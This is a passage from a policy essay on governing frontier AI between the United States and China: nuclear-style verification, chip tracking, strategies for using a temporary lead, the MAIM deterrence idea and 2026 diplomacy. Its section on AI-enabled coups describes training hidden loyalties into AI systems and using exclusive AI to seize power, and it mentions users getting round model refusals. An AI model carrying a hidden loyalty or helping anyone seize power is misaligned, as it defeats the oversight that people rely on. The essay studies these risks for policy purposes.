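Baker's 2023 comparison with nuclear verification ends in "qualified optimism". He looked at inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American and Soviet or Russian limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure, but weaker inspections had repeatedly missed secret sites in Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker acknowledges that governments had seldom tried to cheat under the stronger systems, so the lack of known failures is limited evidence that those systems would have detected cheating.

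Baker concluded that, if governments prepared, verifying a limit on large training runs would mostly pose no worse problems than those they had already accepted in nuclear agreements. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an initial inspection system that they could easily expand. Nuclear inspectors started with research reactors and gained wider powers over several decades. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspection, or less.

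The comparison may make the politics look easier than they are, because Baker counts a problem as manageable if governments accepted something at least as difficult in one nuclear agreement. Two rivals might not accept all these burdens together, for a technology on which much more of their economies may depend. Baker points out that governments will probably tolerate less inconvenience for AI than for nuclear weapons while they give its dangers a lower priority.

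His evidence also shows that inspectors depend heavily on intelligence agencies, which supplied most or all of the initial information in three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities. Inspectors may find less evidence of a secret AI site, which needs power and cooling but doesn't release uranium particles that they can pick up on a cloth.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a different objection. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against agreed standards, but no comparable method can establish in advance that an AI system will not cause harm. This objection is strong against a treaty that requires models to be "safe", but weaker against a limit on chips or computing operations, which inspectors can measure. However, a model may be harmless above such a limit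 or dangerous below it.

Hatz lists further differences that critics have raised: AI has many civilian uses, much of it is digital, private companies do most of the work, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Daley adds that some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity, which a country expecting a permanent lead in AI would have little reason to accept.

These objections weaken the case that AI verification would go the way nuclear verification did, but many of Baker's methods don't depend on that comparison. Inspectors can count chips and watch factory gates even if AI is unlike nuclear weapons. Ruling out a small secret project would be much harder.

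### What inspectors could use now

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Baker and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle, but they expect that governments could evade most of the technical verification methods until researchers have done much more work.

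| Method | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Long used in other fields; could start soon |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Available, but can miss small or disguised sites |
| Secure processing inside chips | On the market and in pilot use, with a poor security record |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Tried in research; vulnerable to faked results |
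| Network taps and power meters | Basic devices exist; the analysis needed for verification is unfinished |
| A worldwide chip register | A proposal, using methods with nuclear precedents |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Mostly a proposal; tamper-proofing is unsolved |

Confidential computing, which processes data securely inside a chip, lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. AISI has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety tests. Those partners were cooperating, but a treaty would need the technology to withstand a government that owned the chips and wanted to cheat.

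The technology's record so far is discouraging. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security technology. Faults in a chip's design often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is one reason to prefer separate devices that inspectors could attach to chips already in use, although close monitoring would still require making and installing millions of them.

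An agreement signed now would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers. Large AI projects still involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to an early version of Gemini. Governments also know how to encourage whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. However, a government could give a secret project to a small group of loyal staff, and that group could become even smaller as AI takes over more of the research.

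## Should a temporary lead be used to restrict, to share or to prepare?

A few American companies have AI abilities that nobody else has, and they can usually expect to keep that lead for some months. People disagree about how to use the time. Some want to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Others want the democracies to get further ahead and then bargain with China. A third group wants to bring other countries in as part-owners, and a fourth would rather strengthen the world's defences before the abilities spread. A government could do a little of each, but it would have only a few months for all of them, and the aims sometimes conflict. For example, it is hard to share a model with many countries and also keep its weights secret.

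### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should restrict the most capable AI much as they restrict the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. They want these restrictions to keep it from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, but don't expect to keep it from China. They think the great powers share an interest in denying it to dangerous actors, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons after 1968.

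They propose three kinds of restriction. Governments would track high-end chips from sale to disposal, partly through software in the chips that reports their location. Companies would guard model weights against theft, including by their own employees. Companies would also build models that refuse dangerous requests, and watch for customers who try to get round the refusals.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what worries people. Almost as an afterthought, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted would be far more toxic. A list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to make the substance and deliver it.

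Michael Horowitz, whose theory of how weapons spread came up earlier, argues with Lauren Kahn in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the nuclear model is a mistake for AI. Export controls on nuclear goods work because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, and the few firms that dominate the industry will eventually have rivals. They also point out that even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while an old AI model is just worse than a new one. In their view, export controls delay the spread of AI, and governments still have to decide what to do with that time.

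Their point about chips is stronger against a plan to hold back China than against a plan to hold back terrorists, who are not going to build a chip industry. But terrorists don't need one if they can download a capable model and run it on a rented server. Keeping AI from them therefore depends less on tracking chips than on whether companies publish their models' weights, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Without China's cooperation, the American measures would delay a terrorist group by about half a year, which is how far open models lag behind closed ones.

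Horowitz and Kahn also doubted in 2025 whether AI helps unskilled people build terrible weapons. The British government's 2026 tests show large gains in AI's hacking ability, although they don't measure how much a beginner could do with it. The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. If the danger turns out to be small, strict controls would hinder AI's many other uses for little benefit. Horowitz and Kahn would rather give the job of managing the risk to bodies like those that set standards for aircraft and medicines.

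### Getting ahead and then bargaining

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out a more ambitious use for a lead in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, building powerful AI quickly and denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to become militarily superior and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that as more countries joined, even the coalition's adversaries would find it better to accept the deal than to keep competing.

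This proposal relies more directly than any other current one on the idea that a leader can trade its advantage for restraint. It has the same commitment problem that spoiled the Baruch Plan. China would have to give up competing first and trust the coalition to keep sharing afterwards, and the coalition's superior military makes that promise harder to believe. The coalition could make its promise more credible by handing over benefits that it can't easily take back, such as medicines and power stations, before it asks for much in return.

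Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, raised a different objection a few days after the essay came out. He thinks nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so it hardly matters who builds it first. People in the industry share some of this worry. Wang wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

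Amodei has since placed more emphasis on slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast to advance, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two essays are compatible if the purpose of a lead is to give its holder time to be careful. But the lead is short. If American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a three-month pause would use up nearly half of that, and perhaps more.

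Other critics doubt that any lead can buy a worthwhile agreement with a real enemy. This view has long had supporters at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research group. Its first president, Colin Gray, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only between countries friendly enough not to need it. The superpowers' treaties of 1972 and 1987 count against his argument, since both sides still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. But the 1987 treaty, which had more intrusive inspections, had to wait for Gorbachev, so politics mattered at least as much as bargaining strength. Even if a coalition got everything Amodei wanted, the Chinese government might still prefer to be poorer and independent.

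### Sharing control

Emery‑Xu and colleagues compare four arrangements for military AI: "NPT+", close monitoring of AI development everywhere, a single international monopoly, and the dominance of one power. Under NPT+, states stop the technology from reaching more countries and agree on norms for its use by those that have it. They consider it the only international option with a strong precedent. Although it is grouped with plans for sharing, NPT+ resembles the restrictive proposals because the countries that already have the technology keep it. Other countries get benefits in return, as non-nuclear countries get help with nuclear energy.

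That return would probably have to be much larger for AI. A country that gives up the bomb can still run its factories and hospitals as well as anyone, but one that gave up the best AI might fall behind in almost everything, so it would need reliable access to somebody else's. Emery‑Xu and colleagues mention providing this access over the internet. But the owner could then cut off a whole country, and a government that would depend on foreign AI for its tax system might find it harder to give up its own AI than to give up the bomb.

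NPT+ also requires little of the leading states. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. Great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the IAEA carries out in smaller countries. Inspections are even harder to accept for cyber weapons because, while counting shells doesn't make them less explosive, a cyber weapon may stop working once the other side knows which flaw it exploits.

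William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, favour shared ownership. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers how countries might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Earlier writers had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar expect AGI to be mainly a commercial product, so they consider the satellite organisation Intelsat a closer match. They argue that the United States gained more from Intelsat than it would have gained alone, and that its partners gained too.

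Shares in a joint AI project are worth less to its partners when the product could also win wars. If most of the computers were in Texas, the American government could seize them whatever the voting rules were. Barnard and colleagues faced the same problem with atomic plants in 1946 and wanted to spread them among several nations. AI partners would also have some protection through the supply chain, because the Netherlands supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the chips, and both could refuse to supply the next generation. But a refusal would take a year or two to have much effect, and by then the new owners might have done whatever they wanted with the seized system.

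An Intelsat for AGI would also probably begin without China, as the original began without the Soviet Union. In that case, it could widen the group that holds the lead but do little to end the rivalry.

### Preparing for the spread

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks that trying to stop AI abilities from spreading is the wrong way to prevent misuse. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". As an ability becomes cheaper to produce, governments need ever more intrusive controls to keep people from getting it. Toner would accept that the ability will spread and use the buffer to find out what it can do, warn the people at risk and strengthen their defences.

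Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, because hospitals, courts and companies are slow to change how they work. They also doubt that a model's own safeguards can prevent much misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether a salesman or a fraudster will send it. The email provider has a better chance of detecting fraud, since it can see that the same message has gone to a million people.

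Preparation works well when defences improve faster than the ability spreads. Whether they do varies greatly from case to case. The figures below are invented and assume that defenders protect half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months, so the unprotected share after *t* months is 0.5 to the power *t*/*h*.

| Time to protect half of what remains | Unprotected after 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
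|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 3 months | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 24 months | 84% | 77% | 71% |

Web browsers, which mostly update themselves, may belong in the first row. Hospital equipment and power stations are closer to the last, as are the ventilation systems and vaccine factories that would help against an engineered disease. A six-month buffer is nearly enough in the first row, but in the last even a year leaves most systems exposed, and three extra months of restriction hardly help. Restriction and preparation work best together in the middle row, where an extra three months halves the number of unprotected systems.

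The percentages can also be misleading, because an attacker who only wants to hurt somebody needs just one unprotected target. With a disease that spreads from person to person, one success might cause a disaster. This is the hardest case for relying on preparation, and it is why many of the people most worried about biological risks still want restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that restrictions make defences worse. If only a few companies may work with the most capable models, fewer people can study how they fail or build protection around them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to avoid this problem by giving a dangerous model to selected defenders first. That was a sensible use of a short lead, but it mainly helped organisations large or important enough for Anthropic to choose. A small hospital has to wait for its software suppliers. Defenders also lose every month that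 a company keeps a dangerous ability secret, because the lead begins when the company discovers it.

### The danger of one owner

All these proposals assume that the leader can be trusted with the technology, or at least trusted more than the alternatives. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar question this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power illegally has always required soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove much of that protection.

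Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. The head of a company or government could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then use in good faith, for example in the armed forces. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before anyone else has anything similar.

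The third route depends directly on a monopoly, so it becomes more dangerous when restrictions lengthen that monopoly. But a country can be far ahead even if no single company in it is. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a rival from OpenAI within weeks, so Anthropic's managers had very little time to exploit their lead, even if they had wanted to. If the US government merged the leading companies into one national project, it might extend its lead over China, but it would certainly remove those domestic rivals. People who compare AI with the Manhattan Project seldom say enough about this drawback.

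Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks comparisons with the bomb often lead AI policy astray, but she finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and the heads of AI companies likewise decide, more or less alone, whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Gibbons also notes that, unlike in a nuclear attack, the harm from a released model comes later, through the people who misuse it, so a company can more easily tell itself that somebody else caused it.

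With a single developer, safety also depends on a single set of safeguards. Suppose each developer's safeguards have a 10 percent chance of failing badly. With five developers whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, but the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. One developer is therefore safer if a single failure would be a catastrophe, while five are safer if the other four can contain the damage when one developer's safeguards fail.

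This may explain part of the disagreement between Hendrycks and colleagues, who have engineered diseases in mind, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who write more about fraud and ordinary cyberattacks. Real failures are not independent, because the companies train their models in similar ways. If all five companies tended to fail together, having five would offer much less protection, but it would also add less risk.

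### Outside oversight and joint ownership

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to give several institutions access to the most powerful abilities, so that no small group has them alone, but they don't conclude that everyone should have every model. A legislature with AI as good as the president's could at least notice what the president's AI was doing. Companies would also tell outsiders what their best models can do. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers themselves, and independent experts would check the systems for hidden loyalties.

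The owner of the technology usually controls what overseers see, which weakens oversight. An auditor can check the models a company shows it and still miss one that the company has hidden. If the government is planning to seize power, its own inspectors won't help much. Oversight works better when auditors are permanently inside the company and staff can report to several bodies, because plotters then have to deceive or silence more people. Their plot again depends on human cooperation, which restores some of the old protection.

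Joint ownership goes further, because one government can't legally change the rules alone. Hadshar worked on both the coup paper and the Intelsat proposal, probably not by coincidence. But if the joint project became the world's only source of advanced AI, whoever captured it would have no rival. A jointly owned project that others can still compete with is less dangerous in this respect, though it does less to prevent a race.

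### Why a rival might attack first

Hendrycks and colleagues think no great power could safely try for a monopoly. If one country were about to build superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the result or lost it. A country that kept control might gain a "strategic monopoly", in which even nuclear weapons no longer protected its rivals, for instance because AI could find every hidden submarine. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. They could secretly corrupt its training runs or, if that failed, bomb its data centres.

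The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and they believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They hope the threat alone will deter anyone from trying. To keep deterrence stable, they propose that governments tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

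MAIM differs greatly from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a country has to strike before anything has happened, based on a guess about how close its rival is to dominance. In an invented example, China rates the harm from American dominance at 100 and the harm from American retaliation at 15, and it thinks sabotage would prevent dominance half the time. If China puts the chance of imminent dominance at 20 percent, the expected benefit of sabotage is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10, which is less than the harm from retaliation, so it waits. If a rumour raises that estimate to 40 percent, the expected benefit is 20 and China attacks, even though the American project has not changed.

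Governments have misjudged rivals' weapons programmes before. American analysts misread China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Groves's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was off by some fifteen years. More openness would reduce such errors, but it would also show a rival where to strike. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also make the decision to attack easier.

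MAIM is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to win first and bargain afterwards. A lead big enough to force China to accept a deal might also make China attack. Amodei's coalition could reply that its lead would grow gradually and that it would offer China benefits throughout, so there might never be an obvious moment to strike. That is possible, but it depends on China believing the offer. A smaller lead, or one that several countries share, would give a rival less to fear and probably less reason to make concessions.

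### What governments have done

The American government has mostly chosen to protect its lead and let AI companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

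People worried about exclusive control have asked for outside auditors, among other protections. But under a voluntary accord, a company can ignore findings it dislikes, and companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. The accord could still be useful if investors or insurers started to insist on good audits, or if Congress later made the same duties mandatory.

The United States and China also held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements,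 which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI".

Before two governments can use an incident channel, each has to hear about the incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need rules requiring their own companies to report serious cases. They would then have to agree how serious a case must be before one warns the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country might qualify. This kind of cooperation would be just as useful if neither country had a lead, and more useful if more countries joined.

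Bessent slightly broadened the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip limits again, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

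Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it. Checking would be very hard, since a missile launched by a machine looks the same as one launched by an officer. Few leaders want to hand such decisions to a machine, so each side gives up little by making the promise, which may be why they could agree on it.

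Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He gave no sign that he would trade any of that lead for Chinese restraint. Access to advanced chips, the most obvious thing to offer, may also be losing its value. Bessent reported that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, while China built its own chip industry, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

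Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to as much as the current relationship allows. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the American lead is currently too small to persuade China to stop competing, and the Americans value it too much to trade it away.

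The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. By the end of the Shenzhen summit, they had announced no limit on how powerful a model either country could train.
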